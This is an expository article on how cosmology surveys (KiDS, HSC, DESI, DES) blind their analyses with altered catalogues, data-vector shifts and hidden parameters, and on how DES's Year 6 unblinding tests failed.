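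The team ran the whole analysis on all four columns, including the tests for faults, the corrections and the covariance matrices. A patch of sky could pass a test in one column and fail it in another, and the analysis had to allow for this. Analysts also left the column numbers off their results so that the team could unblind in stages. Before publication they sent the results to Bartelmann, who could then verify that nothing changed after he revealed the true column. Members promised not to deliberately work out which column was true. The first results used less than a tenth of the final survey area, so the blinding made little difference to them, and Kuijken and colleagues describe it as a dry run for the larger analyses to come.

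Later KiDS analyses reduced the number of versions to three and made the shifts smaller. In the main shear analysis of the completed survey, *KiDS-Legacy*, the false catalogues changed S8 by up to 2σ in either direction, or about 0.04. The original limit of 20 per cent in the shapes corresponds to a change in S8 of roughly 0.16. Smaller shifts are enough for a more precise survey, and a 2σ shift can still remove a mild disagreement with Planck. The true catalogue was equally likely to give the highest, the middle or the lowest S8.

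### Altering the redshifts instead

Altered copies of the galaxy shapes cannot blind a team that already knows the true ones. Hildebrandt, Köhlinger and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *KiDS+VIKING-450*, which added infrared images to an earlier KiDS data set. The infrared data improved the redshifts, but the ellipticities were the ones the team had already unblinded for the previous analysis, KiDS-450.

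The KiDS team hid the redshifts of a smaller sample of galaxies, measured from spectra, that it used to estimate how far away the lensed galaxies were. It sent this sample to Bartelmann, who returned it with three redshift columns, two of them false. The team deleted its own copy before the altered one arrived. False redshifts change the inferred S8 because light from a more distant galaxy passes more matter on its way to us. If a team places its galaxies too far away, it expects too much lensing and infers too low an S8.

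The analysis sorted galaxies into five redshift slices. One false version shifted the mean redshift by 0.015 in the nearest slice, rising to 0.04 in the farthest, and the other shifted it by twice as much. The shifts had to be coherent across the slices because the fit includes a nuisance parameter for each slice's mean redshift. If Bartelmann had shifted only the farthest slice, that slice would have implied a different S8 from the other four, and the fit could have restored agreement by moving it back towards its true redshift. The analysts would have seen an unusual value for that nuisance parameter and suspected a false version. With coherent shifts, all five slices imply the same wrong S8, so moving any of them would not improve the fit. The nuisance parameters stay near zero, even though the largest shift, 0.08, was about seven times the uncertainty the team had assigned to that slice.

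Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that the fit would also fail to reveal a real error that shifted all the slices together. Such an error is quite possible. When they calibrated the redshifts with a different reference catalogue, similar to those DES and HSC were using at the time, the mean redshifts fell by 0.04 to 0.09 and the disagreement with Planck weakened. These redshift changes are about as large as the ones Bartelmann had hidden. A good fit and well-behaved nuisance parameters are therefore weak evidence that the redshifts are right overall.

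The scheme was a rather weak blind. The highest and lowest versions differed by only about 1σ in S8, while the true result was 2.3σ below Planck's. Anyone who saw the three values could tell that the result would be below Planck's whichever version was real. The analysts looked at plots of the parameters during the project, which helped them find two errors in their software. In every version, the fit gave an Ωm of about 0.15 and a σ8 of about 1.1, both far from plausible values. S8 looked normal, since 1.1 × √(0.15/0.3) is 0.78. If the team had hidden Ωm and σ8 as well, it would have had to find these errors some other way.

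### HSC's two tiers

HSC falsifies the calibration of the measured galaxy shapes but leaves the shapes themselves unchanged. Software that measures faint galaxies over- or underestimates the shear by some fraction m, called the multiplicative bias. Astronomers estimate m from simulated images, list it in the catalogue for each galaxy and divide the measured shear by 1 + m. A false m makes the whole lensing signal stronger or weaker without changing its shape much, which changes the inferred S8, as HSC's first-year team noted in *Cosmology from cosmic shear power spectra with Subaru Hyper Suprime-Cam first-year data* (2018).

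HSC used a version of this scheme for its Year 3 results, which it published as a set of papers with a common title. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, analysed cosmic shear and describe how the survey made three catalogues in which

m_blind = m_true + dm₁ + dm₂.

HSC hides the true catalogue using the term dm₂, whose values for the three catalogues come from one of three sets, chosen at random: (−0.1, −0.05, 0), (−0.05, 0, 0.05) or (0, 0.05, 0.1). The true catalogue has dm₂ = 0, and a designated person who took no part in any of the cosmological analyses held the key. Each step of 0.05 in m shifts S8 by about 0.05, a spacing the team chose to cover the gap between lensing and the CMB. Suppose the three catalogues give S8 = 0.73, 0.78 and 0.83. HSC agrees with Planck if the last is real, but disagrees badly if the first is. Because the spacing is the same in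 all three sets, analysts can't rule out any catalogue by comparing them, whereas such a comparison might have helped in the first KiDS scheme.

The other term, dm₁, guards against accidental unblinding, which could have happened if the several teams working on the Year 3 data had compared their catalogues. HSC gave separate sets of catalogues to the two shear analyses and to the 3×2pt analyses, each with its own values of dm₁. It encrypted each team's values with the leader's public key, and the leader decrypted them so that the team could subtract them before starting work. Researchers who did not study cosmology received a catalogue with only dm₁, the lighter protection, according to *The three-year shear catalog of the Subaru Hyper Suprime-Cam SSP Survey* (2021).

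HSC could alter galaxy shapes in a 3×2pt analysis, even though Muir and colleagues found no change to the catalogue that kept lensing and clustering consistent. A rough calculation suggests why. On large scales, the shear–shear correlation is proportional to σ8², the position–shear correlation to bσ8² and the position–position correlation to b²σ8², where b is the galaxy bias. Multiplying every shear by f multiplies the first by f² and the second by f, and leaves the third unchanged. Multiplying σ8 by f and dividing b by f would change the correlations in exactly the same way.

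The match breaks down on small scales, and the method cannot hide w, which Muir and colleagues also wanted to conceal. It appears to be good enough for a ΛCDM analysis on moderately large scales. In another *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* paper, which presents the measurements for HSC's 3×2pt analyses, More, Sugiyama and colleagues (2023) report that the false catalogues passed the same tests for faults as the true one. They measured and fitted all three catalogues in the same way so that χ² could not accidentally reveal which was real.

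The second tier hides the parameter values, as DES does. Miyatake, Sugiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results*, removed the scale from any plot that compared measurements with theory. Before plotting a posterior, their software subtracted the central value of the main analysis without displaying it. Analysts could see whether a different choice of scales raised or lowered S8, but not its value, so they could not compare their results with Planck's. The two tiers back each other up because learning the result requires both seeing a parameter value and knowing that it came from the true catalogue, so a single accidental disclosure isn't enough.

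Miyatake and colleagues lifted the two tiers in turn on 3 December 2022, first revealing the parameter values for all three catalogues and, a few hours later, learning which catalogue was real. They had agreed beforehand, as had Li and colleagues, to publish the result whatever it was and to leave the method unchanged. This commitment is meant to stop a team that dislikes its unblinded result from shelving the paper or continuing to look for errors, which altered data can't prevent. The promise relies on the team's word, however, whereas KiDS's first arrangement also gave an outsider a copy of the results to compare with the published version.

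### A quantity that the altered shapes cannot hide

A later HSC analysis, *Hyper Suprime-Cam Y3 results* (2025), had to replace the catalogue blind because it used shear ratios. These compare how strongly the same foreground galaxies distort two groups of more distant ones. The ratio depends on the distances of the two groups, so it can expose errors in their redshifts. Making every shear 5 per cent too large would not change the ratio, so all three of HSC's catalogues would have given the same answer.

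The team instead made four versions of the redshift distributions, one of them true, and ran the full analysis with each. It shifted only the two most distant of its four slices, because the other two already had a robust calibration. How much this hid depends on how freely the fit could adjust the redshifts. Miyatake and colleagues note that the 2023 shear analyses put almost no prior constraint on the redshift errors in those two slices. If the 2025 team did the same, the fit would have undone each false shift and returned nearly the same S8 every time. The blind would then have left S8 visible and hidden only the size of the redshift error, which the shear ratios were meant to measure. The KiDS shifts stayed hidden partly because the priors on the redshifts were narrow.

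### The cost of working in triplicate

Running the whole analysis on several catalogues takes more computing. Kuijken and colleagues put the increase at a factor of four, but thought it had one benefit, because it led the team to write scripts that automate the whole analysis. Teams also have more to write. HSC's first-year team prepared three complete versions of *Cosmological constraints from cosmic shear two-point correlation functions* (2019) before it learned which catalogue was real. The *KiDS-Legacy* team drafted its paper with results from all three catalogues and took it through internal review, leaving only the discussion and conclusions to write after unblinding.

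To save time, Hildebrandt and colleagues ran the main analysis on all three versions of the redshifts but most of the further tests on only one, picked at random. That version turned out to be false, so they had to repeat all those tests after unblinding. With three versions, this shortcut fails two times out of three, and each failure requires the second run that Kuijken and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

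The 2026 KiDS analysis of third-order shear, also called *KiDS-Legacy*, hid the true data among altered versions using less computation. The team applied three secret shifts, one of them zero, to the data vector, so they had to measure the correlations only once instead of once for each of three altered catalogues. This matters for third-order statistics, which involve triangles of galaxies instead of pairs and took 250 hours of processor time to measure.

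This blind may have had a weakness, because the team combined its third-order data with unaltered second-order measurements that KiDS had already published. If the data are sound, the true third-order version should agree with those measurements better than a version with a large shift. An analyst could therefore have guessed which version was real, unless the shifts were small compared with the errors of the third-order data.

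### When the team needs to see the true shapes

The more serious drawback appeared in the main *KiDS-Legacy* analysis. Early in the blinded work, the data failed the test for B modes, or swirling patterns. The altered catalogues did not hide the failure, but a B-mode test shows only that something is wrong, not where. The fault was in the astrometry, the measurement of positions on the sky. In some areas, repeated exposures of the same galaxies did not line up well enough, and the team eventually removed 46.6 square degrees.

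The obvious way to look for a local fault is to compare the new shapes with those in an older catalogue, patch by patch, because a correlation function averages over the whole survey and blurs a pattern confined to a few areas. But the KiDS analysts already had the true shapes from their previous release. They had to limit comparisons with the three new catalogues, because how much each differed from the old one could have revealed which was real. In a note to future surveys, they state that the blinding hampered the diagnosis of subtle faults. They do not estimate how much time they lost, and they found the fault before unblinding, so the evidence points to a slower search rather than a wrong result. Simulated tests of a blind are unlikely to reveal this problem, because a simulated survey has no older catalogue to compare with.

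HSC's approach should suffer less from this problem. Its blind changes only the listed calibration, so analysts can in principle compare the measured ellipticities with older ones without learning anything about dm₂, though they would still have to avoid comparing the calibrated shears. However, anyone who knows the true calibration can undo HSC's blind, whereas KiDS gave its analysts no unaltered column that they could recognize.

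The DECADE team avoided the problem because it had blinded only its data vector, so its members could inspect the shapes freely and compare them with other surveys. For a small team debugging a new catalogue, this freedom is worth the weaker protection. Altered copies offer better protection in a large collaboration, where many people measure correlations for many purposes and somebody is more likely to plot the true result by accident. Even so, the *KiDS-Legacy* experience is a reason to move the blind to the data vector once a survey has older shapes to compare with, provided that the team encrypts the true measurements, as the third-order team did.

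## How does DESI hide distances and growth in a map of galaxies?

DESI measures redshifts rather than galaxy shapes, so its blinding has to alter the redshifts. Each of the instrument's 5,000 optical fibres collects light from one galaxy or quasar (a galactic centre so bright that it is visible across most of the observable universe). The survey set out to measure about 40 million redshifts in five years. Cosmologists turn these into a three-dimensional map and study how the galaxies cluster.

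### Three signals in one map

Pressure waves travelled through the hot plasma of the early universe until it cooled and released its light. The distance they had covered by then now measures about 148 Mpc, and galaxies are still slightly more likely to lie that far apart than a little nearer or farther. Cosmologists call this pattern baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO) and use its length, r_d, as a standard ruler. The angle the ruler spans on the sky gives the distance D_M to the galaxies, and the range of redshifts it spans along the line of sight gives the expansion rate H when the galaxies emitted their light.

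To draw the map, the team must assume a reference cosmology. It then reports how far the ruler departs from its expected length in each direction:

α⊥ = (D_M / r_d) / (D_M / r_d)_ref

α∥ = (H r_d)_ref / (H r_d).

Both equal 1 if the reference is right. If it is wrong, the ruler usually looks longer in one direction than in the other, which cosmologists call the Alcock–Paczynski effect.

The motions of galaxies also affect the map. Galaxies fall towards dense regions, and this velocity adds to or subtracts from the redshift due to expansion. A galaxy on the near side of a cluster is falling away from us and looks farther away than it is, while one on the far side looks nearer, so the cluster appears squashed along the line of sight. The strength of these redshift-space distortions (RSD) depends on the growth rate f, which describes how fast structure is forming. In ΛCDM, f is approximately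 Ωm(z)^0.55, where Ωm(z) is matter's share of the total energy density at redshift z. Surveys measure the product fσ8.

The largest scales carry a trace of inflation, the burst of expansion thought to have produced the first density fluctuations. The simplest models predict that these fluctuations were almost exactly Gaussian. A parameter f_NL measures the departure from this, and a value far above 0.01 would rule those models out. It would change the power spectrum P(k), the strength of clustering at wavenumber k, where small k means large scales:

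P(k) = [b + b_Φ f_NL / T(k)]² P_m(k).

Here b is the galaxy bias, P_m is the matter power spectrum, and b_Φ describes how galaxies respond to non-Gaussianity. T(k) falls roughly as k² towards large scales, so the extra term grows there.

### Into a hidden cosmology and back

The method of Brieden and colleagues moves galaxies only along the line of sight. Surveys like DESI choose their targets from existing images, so the galaxies' positions on the sky are already known. Corrections for dust and poor image quality depend on those positions, and because the blinding doesn't change them, analysts can test the corrections as usual.

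To hide the distances, a program converts each redshift z into a distance with a hidden cosmology. It then finds the redshift z′ that has the same distance in the reference cosmology, and writes z′ into the catalogue:

D_M(z′, reference) = D_M(z, hidden).

In one case Brieden and colleagues tested, the reference cosmology has Ωm = 0.31 and w = −1, and the hidden cosmology has Ωm = 0.279 and w = −1.1. A galaxy at z = 0.600 is 1,586 Mpc/h away in the hidden cosmology. In the reference cosmology, that distance corresponds to a redshift of 0.622, so the blinded catalogue lists 0.622. An analyst who converts this redshift with the reference cosmology gets 1,586 Mpc/h, whereas the true redshift would have given 1,538 Mpc/h.

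Suppose that the reference happens to be the truth. The BAO ruler still spans the same angle on the sky, but the galaxies now seem 3 per cent farther away, so the ruler looks about 3 per cent too long. The analyst finds α⊥ = 1,538/1,586 = 0.970 where the true data would give 1. Along the line of sight, the blind stretches the gaps between galaxies by the ratio of the two expansion rates, and α∥ comes out at 0.950. In general,

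α⊥′ / α⊥ = D_M(z, reference) / D_M(z, hidden)

α∥′ / α∥ = H(z, hidden) / H(z, reference),

where the primes mark blinded values. The fitted cosmology moves the opposite way from the hidden one. In this example it would have Ωm = 0.341 and w = −0.9. The blind leaves H0 alone because distances in the map are in units of Mpc/h, from which H0 drops out.

The team should convert the limits of its redshift slices in the same way. When Brieden and colleagues kept the limits fixed, about 5 per cent of the galaxies left each slice at the far end and about as many entered at the near end. The blinded and original results came from slightly different sets of galaxies, which made the shift less predictable.

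### Faking a different growth rate

Hiding the growth rate takes more work because the shift depends on each galaxy's surroundings. The program smooths the galaxy map over about 10 Mpc/h and calculates how far gravity has displaced matter at each point since the early universe. It borrows this calculation from a routine step in BAO analysis called reconstruction. If Ψ is the part of the displacement along the line of sight, RSD shift a galaxy's apparent position by about fΨ. The program takes out this shift for the reference growth rate and puts it back for a hidden one:

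r′ = r + (f_hidden − f_ref) Ψ.

The measured growth rate should then become f′ = f + f_hidden − f_ref.

For the galaxy at z = 0.600, the reference growth rate is 0.78, and one of the tests used a hidden rate of 0.70. If gravity has displaced the galaxy by 5 Mpc/h towards a cluster behind it, the blind moves it 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 Mpc/h back towards us. This lowers its redshift by about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the shift that hides the distance. Galaxies on the far side of the cluster move away from us, so the cluster looks less squashed. σ8 stays unblinded because the method cannot change the pattern of galaxies across the sky.

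The program fakes the growth rate before it changes the distances. If it changed the distances first, it would calculate the displacements from a map with wrong distances, and Brieden and colleagues found that this adds small, avoidable errors.

### What DESI chose to hide

*Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme for the DESI 2024 analysis* (Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes how DESI adapted the method for its first data release, DR1. DESI wanted to test whether dark energy changes with time, so it let w vary as w0 + wa(1 − a), where a = 1/(1 + z) is the size of the universe relative to today. The team listed 1,000 random pairs of w0 and wa. According to *DESI 2024 II* (2024), it then used a random integer to choose one pair from the list and blinded all its galaxies and quasars with that pair.

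The team allowed only pairs that kept α⊥ and α∥ within 3 per cent of 1 at redshifts from 0.4 to 2.1 and changed f by no more than 10 per cent. It based these limits roughly on how well earlier surveys had measured these quantities. In one simulated DESI sample, the error on the average of the two α parameters was about 1.3 per cent, so the blind could move a single result by a little over two error bars.

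Changing the distances changes the volume of the map and therefore the overall strength of clustering. DESI's program chooses the growth rate f that cancels this change, rather than drawing f separately. The blinded data should then cluster about as strongly as the simulated catalogues, or mocks, that the team compares them with. The drawback is that anyone who discovers w0 and wa can also calculate the growth shift.

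### Weights that imitate non-Gaussianity

Shifting galaxies' redshifts cannot reproduce the effect of f_NL well, so DESI hides f_NL with weights. Every galaxy in the catalogue already has a weight that corrects for missed observations and uneven image quality. In *Blinding scheme for the scale-dependence bias signature of local primordial non-Gaussianity*, Chaussidon, de Mattia and colleagues (2024) estimate the matter density on large scales and multiply each of its Fourier modes by b_Φ f_hidden / (b T(k)). A galaxy's blinding weight is 1 plus the value of the resulting field at its position. They multiply this weight by the ordinary one so that analysts cannot tell the two apart. Smoothing over 30 Mpc/h keeps the false signal away from the scales that matter for BAO and RSD.

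Blinding is particularly important for this measurement. Uneven image quality creates false large-scale patterns that resemble non-Gaussianity. Teams remove these patterns by fitting templates, and they usually judge the correction partly by the power spectrum. An overly aggressive correction also removes real clustering, so an analyst who expects f_NL to be zero could keep adjusting the correction until the measured value is zero.

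The weights also had to account for the random noise from having a finite number of galaxies. The program estimates the density from the galaxies themselves, so without a correction it would add more false signal where they are sparse. Nearby and distant slices would then appear to have different values of f_NL, and a comparison between them would fail even if the data were sound. Chaussidon and colleagues correct for this by scaling the weights with the local density.

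They studied hidden f_NL values from −50 to 50 but expected DESI to use a narrower range, since DR1 should measure f_NL to about ±15. Planck's result is −0.9 ± 5.1.

### How well the shifts came out

Brieden and colleagues blinded 100 mocks of BOSS, an earlier redshift survey, and the average results followed the formulas closely. The match was worse when they raised the growth rate of the nearer sample by almost 50 per cent, with the formula predicting fσ8 about 1σ above the measured value. They advise teams to keep the hidden shifts below about 3σ.

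They also blinded the real BOSS data. For the more distant sample, the blinded fit gave α⊥ = 0.965. Correcting this with the formula gave 0.995, and the original catalogue gave 0.994 ± 0.019. For fσ8, the blinded, corrected and original values were 0.370, 0.424 and 0.431 ± 0.047.

The goodness of fit was less stable. In the same BOSS fit, χ² was 38.8 for the blinded data and 57.8 for the original, with 57 degrees of freedom. Both values are acceptable, and Brieden and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, since χ² rose about as often as it fell in the mocks. But moving the galaxies changes some of the noise, unlike the data-vector shift used by DES. A data set near a team's χ² threshold could pass while blinded and fail afterwards, or the reverse, so Brieden and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold on mocks.

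For DESI, Andrade and colleagues blinded one mock in 16 ways, combining eight pairs of w0 and wa with f_NL = 20 or −20. In a sample of luminous red galaxies at redshifts from 0.8 to 1.1, the average of the α parameters was between 0 and 1.2 per cent above its expected value, with an error bar of about 1.3 per cent. Their ratio was within 1.4 per cent of its expected value, with an error bar of about 3.8 per cent. Comparing the discrepancies with these error bars is a lenient test, because all 16 versions contain the same galaxies and should share most of their noise. The largest discrepancy in the average occurred for w0 = −1.23 and wa = 0.77, the pair farthest from the reference.

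The fits in this sample were also uneven. The worst had a χ² of 2.38 per degree of freedom, with 39 degrees of freedom, which would fail almost any test. Andrade and colleagues compared the χ² values with their own spread, which is a weak check because one bad fit widens the spread. The four worst fits all came from the same two pairs of w0 and wa. In tests on another type of galaxy, they left out those two pairs because the catalogues had too few random points, which surveys use to describe the area they have covered. If the red-galaxy catalogues had the same shortage, that could explain the poor fits without any fault in the blinding.

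Mocks may lack complications that real data have, so the team also tested the method on DR1 without unblinding it. They blinded the blinded catalogue a second time, with a known pair of w0 and wa at the edge of the permitted region and f_NL = 20, and compared the two sets of results. In most samples, shifting the first set of posteriors by the expected amount did not exactly reproduce the second. Andrade and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the reference cosmology and the one underlying the blinded data. The formulas therefore give a good preview of the unblinded result, but the team still has to rerun the analysis. This test covered only BAO, because DESI had not yet unblinded its growth measurements.

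### Signals the blind was not built for

In principle, altering the catalogue alters every statistic measured from it. These changes may not be consistent with one another, however, because the growth shift relies on a smoothed and approximate density field. *Catalog-level blinding on the bispectrum for DESI-like galaxy surveys* (2024) therefore tests the method in a joint analysis of the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which describes clustering among triples of galaxies. The tests use both simple simulated boxes and mocks with the geometry of a real survey.

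Another example is the turnover, the scale at which the power spectrum peaks, which depends on when matter began to outweigh radiation. *Model-Independent Measurement of the Matter-Radiation Equality Scale in DESI 2024* (2025) tested the DESI blind on one mock and found that changing the hidden w0 and wa made no significant difference to the fit. The f_NL weights did shift the result, because DESI allows hidden values three times larger than Planck's data permit. Without the weights, the blind would not have hidden the turnover. Andrade and colleagues found in their own tests that the weights also changed a parameter that describes the overall slope of the power spectrum. Because the weights affect more than f_NL, analysts have to allow for these shifts when they compare blinded results with predictions.

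### Why the Lyman-alpha forest needs its own blind

Beyond a redshift of about 2, DESI also maps hydrogen gas. Clouds of hydrogen between us and a quasar absorb its light at a wavelength of 1,216 ångströms, known as Lyman-alpha. The expansion of the universe stretches this wavelength by a different amount for each cloud, so the quasar's spectrum contains a "forest" of absorption lines from many redshifts lower than the quasar's own. The blind should shift each part of the spectrum differently, because changing only the quasar's redshift would leave the clouds in the same places on the map.

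In *Alcock-Paczynski blinding scheme for the Lyα forest analysis* (2026), Perez-Sanchez, Beltran and colleagues blind each spectrum after the software has estimated the quasar's own light and divided it out. They treat all the remaining absorption as Lyman-alpha, convert each wavelength into a redshift, and apply the same change of cosmology as for galaxies. They change the quasars' redshifts in the same way, which preserves the correlation between quasars and gas. The shifted wavelengths are unevenly spaced, which would reveal the blind, so the program resamples the spectrum onto a regular grid. The resampling slightly blurs the sharpest features.

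In nearly noiseless simulations, blinding shifted the α parameters by about 2 to 3.5 per cent, to within 0.7 per cent of the predicted values. On real DR1 data, it lowered α∥ from 0.988 to 0.949 and α⊥ from 1.013 to 0.978. Perez-Sanchez and colleagues consider this consistent with the simulations but give no predicted values for comparison. The shifts are around 4 per cent, whereas lowering Ωm by 5 per cent in the simulations moved both parameters by only about 2 per cent. The error bar on α∥ also shrank by about a tenth. The real data show that the method hides the answer, but the simulations are better evidence that the shifts are predictable.

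Silicon absorption in the forest could also partly reveal the blind. Silicon absorbs at 1,207 ångströms, so a line observed at 4,256 ångströms could be hydrogen at a redshift of 2.500 or silicon at 2.526. The blinding program cannot tell them apart and shifts the silicon as if it were hydrogen. Atomic physics fixes the ratio of the two wavelengths, and correlations along single spectra show a peak at that ratio. Blinding displaces the peak slightly. An analyst could use the displacement to tell which direction the blind had moved the result, although working out the amount would be hard. Perez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest adding a second blind to these correlations.

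DESI's published forest analyses have mostly used a simpler blind, which shifts only the final BAO parameters. The new scheme would protect more of the analysis, and teams could use it to blind the forest and galaxy data with the same hidden cosmology before combining them.

### What it would take to undo the blind

Anyone who learns the hidden parameters can reverse the formulas in a minute. Brieden and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a team that has frozen its analysis can see its approximate result before the rerun finishes.

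An analyst could recover the hidden parameters from a few dozen true redshifts. Blinding doesn't change a galaxy's position on the sky, so the analyst can easily find the same galaxy in another catalogue. If DESI's blinded catalogue lists a galaxy at redshift 0.622 and an earlier survey such as BOSS published 0.600, the shift at that redshift is 0.022. Repeating this for galaxies at different redshifts would trace the curve that w0 and wa define, and the growth shift could be calculated from it. The f_NL weights are harder to remove because the analyst would first need to know the ordinary weights.

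The mathematics doesn't prevent this comparison, so DESI relies on its members not to make it. DESI kept the chosen pair of w0 and wa secret even in the validation paper because some DR1 analyses were still blind. The method is much better at preventing accidental unblinding, because the file that analysts work from contains false redshifts, which make every plot from it false too. Brieden and colleagues considered circulating the original catalogue alongside the blinded one. They preferred to give everyone the same blinded version, so that subgroups could check each other's work, and to keep the original inaccessible until unblinding.

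## What is frozen, and what happens when a test fails?

Before unblinding, a team needs a frozen pipeline and unblinding criteria. A frozen pipeline has fixed data cuts, code, models, priors and tests. Unblinding criteria are tests with thresholds that the team wrote down in advance. DES had both for its final 3×2pt analysis, published in January 2026, but the data failed the tests.

In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) used all six years of DES images to measure the shapes of 140 million distant "source" galaxies and the positions of 9 million mostly nearer "lens" galaxies. The matter around the lenses distorts the images of the sources. The team sorted the sources into four redshift bins and the lenses into six.

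### Three levels of blinding

DES blinded the analysis at three levels from the start and lifted them one at a time. At the catalogue level, the software rescaled all galaxy shapes by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. It applied the factor to tanh⁻¹ e, where e is the ellipticity, so that no ellipticity could exceed 1. With a factor of 1.1, an ellipticity of 0.30 becomes 0.33, but 0.90 becomes only 0.92. The team lifted this blind once the catalogue had passed a set of null tests, such as checking that the measured shear does not correlate with the blur that the atmosphere and the telescope add to each image.

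At the next level, the team shifted the data vector with the method of Muir and colleagues. The team could remove the shift only after it had made every choice about measurement and astrophysical modelling and each of the three correlation functions had passed its own null tests.

These choices included the smallest separations to use. For the main analysis, the team excluded position–position correlations below 9 Mpc/h and position–shear correlations below 6 Mpc/h. It also excluded shear correlations where an extreme model of the gas blown out of galaxies would have changed χ² by more than 5. These cuts and a correction for poorly known mass close to the lens galaxies reduced the data's signal-to-noise ratio from 302 to 95.

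The team ran no fits on the shifted data and first fitted the model at the last level, where the correlations were real and the software hid only the values of the cosmological parameters. The analysts would therefore already have the true data vector by the time they found any fault that only a fit could expose.

To pass the last level, the fits had to describe the data well, the three correlation functions had to agree with one another, and the nuisance parameters could not lie too close to the edges of their priors. The team would then recalculate the covariance matrix for the best-fitting cosmology, without looking at its parameters, and repeat the fits and tests before revealing the parameter values.

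The team also set a rule in advance for which results it would highlight. When data constrain some parameters poorly, the posterior mean can differ from the best fit. The team agreed to measure this difference after unblinding, using simulated data, and not to highlight any parameter for which it exceeded 1σ. In the main analysis, the difference was about 0.3σ or less for S8, Ωm and σ8.

### Predicting the data from the fit

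Most of the criteria at the last level relied on a posterior predictive test. The team fits the model to some of the data, which yields many sets of parameters that remain credible. For each set, a program predicts the data under test and adds random noise. This produces a large collection of hypothetical data sets, and the team works out what share of them is less probable than the real one. Doux, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, call this share ΔPPD. If x is the data in the fit and y the data under test, the hypothetical data sets follow the distribution

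P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, Θ) P(Θ | x) dΘ,

and ΔPPD is the fraction of this distribution with a lower probability density than the measured y. A value near 0 means that the real data would be a rare outlier. A value near 1 suggests that the error bars are too large.

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, each with an error of 1, and the first reads 10. The true value is then about 10 ± 1, and the second reading should be 10 ± 1.4 because it has its own error. If the second instrument reads 13, about 3.4 per cent of the hypothetical readings are less probable than that, so ΔPPD is 0.034. Treating the first reading as exact would make the same result a 3σ discrepancy, with a probability of 0.003.

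DES used the test in two ways. To check goodness of fit, the team used the same measurements for x and y, or made y a part of x. To check whether separate measurements agreed, the team, for example, fit two of the correlation functions and predicted the third.

DES required ΔPPD to exceed 0.01, but sound data would not necessarily fail 1 per cent of the time, because a goodness-of-fit test uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. In the extreme case, with one reading and one free parameter, the fit matches the reading exactly and ΔPPD is always 1. Doux and colleagues repeated a small test problem a hundred times with sound data, and the values were less evenly spread between 0 and 1 than true p-values would be. They therefore treat a value below 0.01 as a reason to investigate rather than a measured probability of error.

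### What the test misses, and a comparison it gets wrong

Doux and colleagues tried the test on simulated Year 6 data before DES settled its criteria. They made the position–shear correlation 10 per cent too weak, a 5σ fault, and compared ten noisy data sets with and without the fault. In the goodness-of-fit test on all three correlations, the fault lowered ΔPPD by an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 times its scatter between data sets, depending on the model of galaxy bias.

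The fits made up for much of the mismatch by moving nuisance parameters, the widths of several lens redshift distributions, 1 to 2σ away from their calibration. When Doux and colleagues held the nuisance parameters fixed, ΔPPD fell by 1.7 times its scatter. Large data sets also make the test less sensitive. A 5σ fault typically raises χ² by about 25, but with 600 degrees of freedom, noise alone makes χ² vary by about 35.

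This is why DES also compared the nuisance parameters with their priors. It did so by eye, however, without a numerical threshold.

Comparisons between separate correlations responded better to the simulated fault, but one of them, which predicted the position–position correlation from the other two, also failed when the data were sound. In the more complex bias model, which Doux and colleagues call nonlinear, each lens bin has two bias parameters. The other two correlations constrain these parameters poorly, so their posteriors can shift away from the true values. The position–position correlation depends on the square of the bias, so a small shift causes a larger error in the prediction.

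Before unblinding, DES decided to ignore this comparison for both bias models, although the simulations had shown a serious problem only with the nonlinear one. Doux and colleagues explain that the real analysis described redshift errors in a new way, with additional nuisance parameters that they had not simulated, and they wanted to avoid false alarms. The reason is sensible, but DES gave up a check that had worked for the simpler model in simulations.

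### What DES had changed since Year 3

The Year 3 analysis had the same three levels of blinding. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* reports that the team removed the catalogue blind after it finished validating and calibrating the catalogue. The team could then repeat null tests with the true shapes while the data vectors were still blinded. Before revealing the parameters, the team had to freeze its modelling framework, scale cuts and priors. The correlations measured by two separate programs also had to agree, as did three ways of estimating the redshifts.

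The Year 3 team used an earlier posterior predictive test, again with a threshold of 0.01. The shear analysis in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* calls this threshold arbitrary. The team had to calibrate the test with simulated data, which Doux and colleagues say slowed the unblinding, but the new version takes minutes.

The Year 3 criteria also covered fewer comparisons: the fit to cosmic shear, the fit to the other two correlations together, and the agreement between these two parts. One of the two lens samples passed all three tests but turned out after unblinding to have a fault in its galaxy selection. Later tests on the same sample gave p-values of 0.005 for the joint fit and 0.008 for the position–position correlation predicted from the other two. Year 6 made the joint fit a criterion and added further comparisons between the correlations, but it exempted one, the prediction of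 the position–position correlation that had given 0.008.

The Year 6 team also planned to update the covariance matrix earlier than in Year 3, while the parameters were still hidden. The initial Year 3 matrix assumed poor values for galaxy bias. The corrected entries for the position–position correlation were 40 to 50 per cent smaller, and they helped to reveal a possible error in that correlation, but only after unblinding.

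### The data fail

Several tests failed when Abbott and colleagues ran the first fits at the last level. The table lists the main ΔPPD values with all six lens bins and without lens bin 2, both for the main analysis, which assumes linear galaxy bias, and for the alternative with nonlinear bias.

| Test | Linear, all bins | Linear, no bin 2 | Nonlinear, all bins | Nonlinear, no bin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
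| Fit to shear–shear | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Fit to position–shear and position–position | 0.032 | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.233 |
| Fit to all three | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.076 |
| Shear–shear predicted from the other two | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| Position–shear predicted from the other two | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The fit to the full data set gave a p-value of 0.006. Letting w vary raised it only to 0.007, so a different constant w would not explain the misfit. The shear data alone fitted well, which suggested a problem with the lens galaxies or with how the model connects them to the shear.

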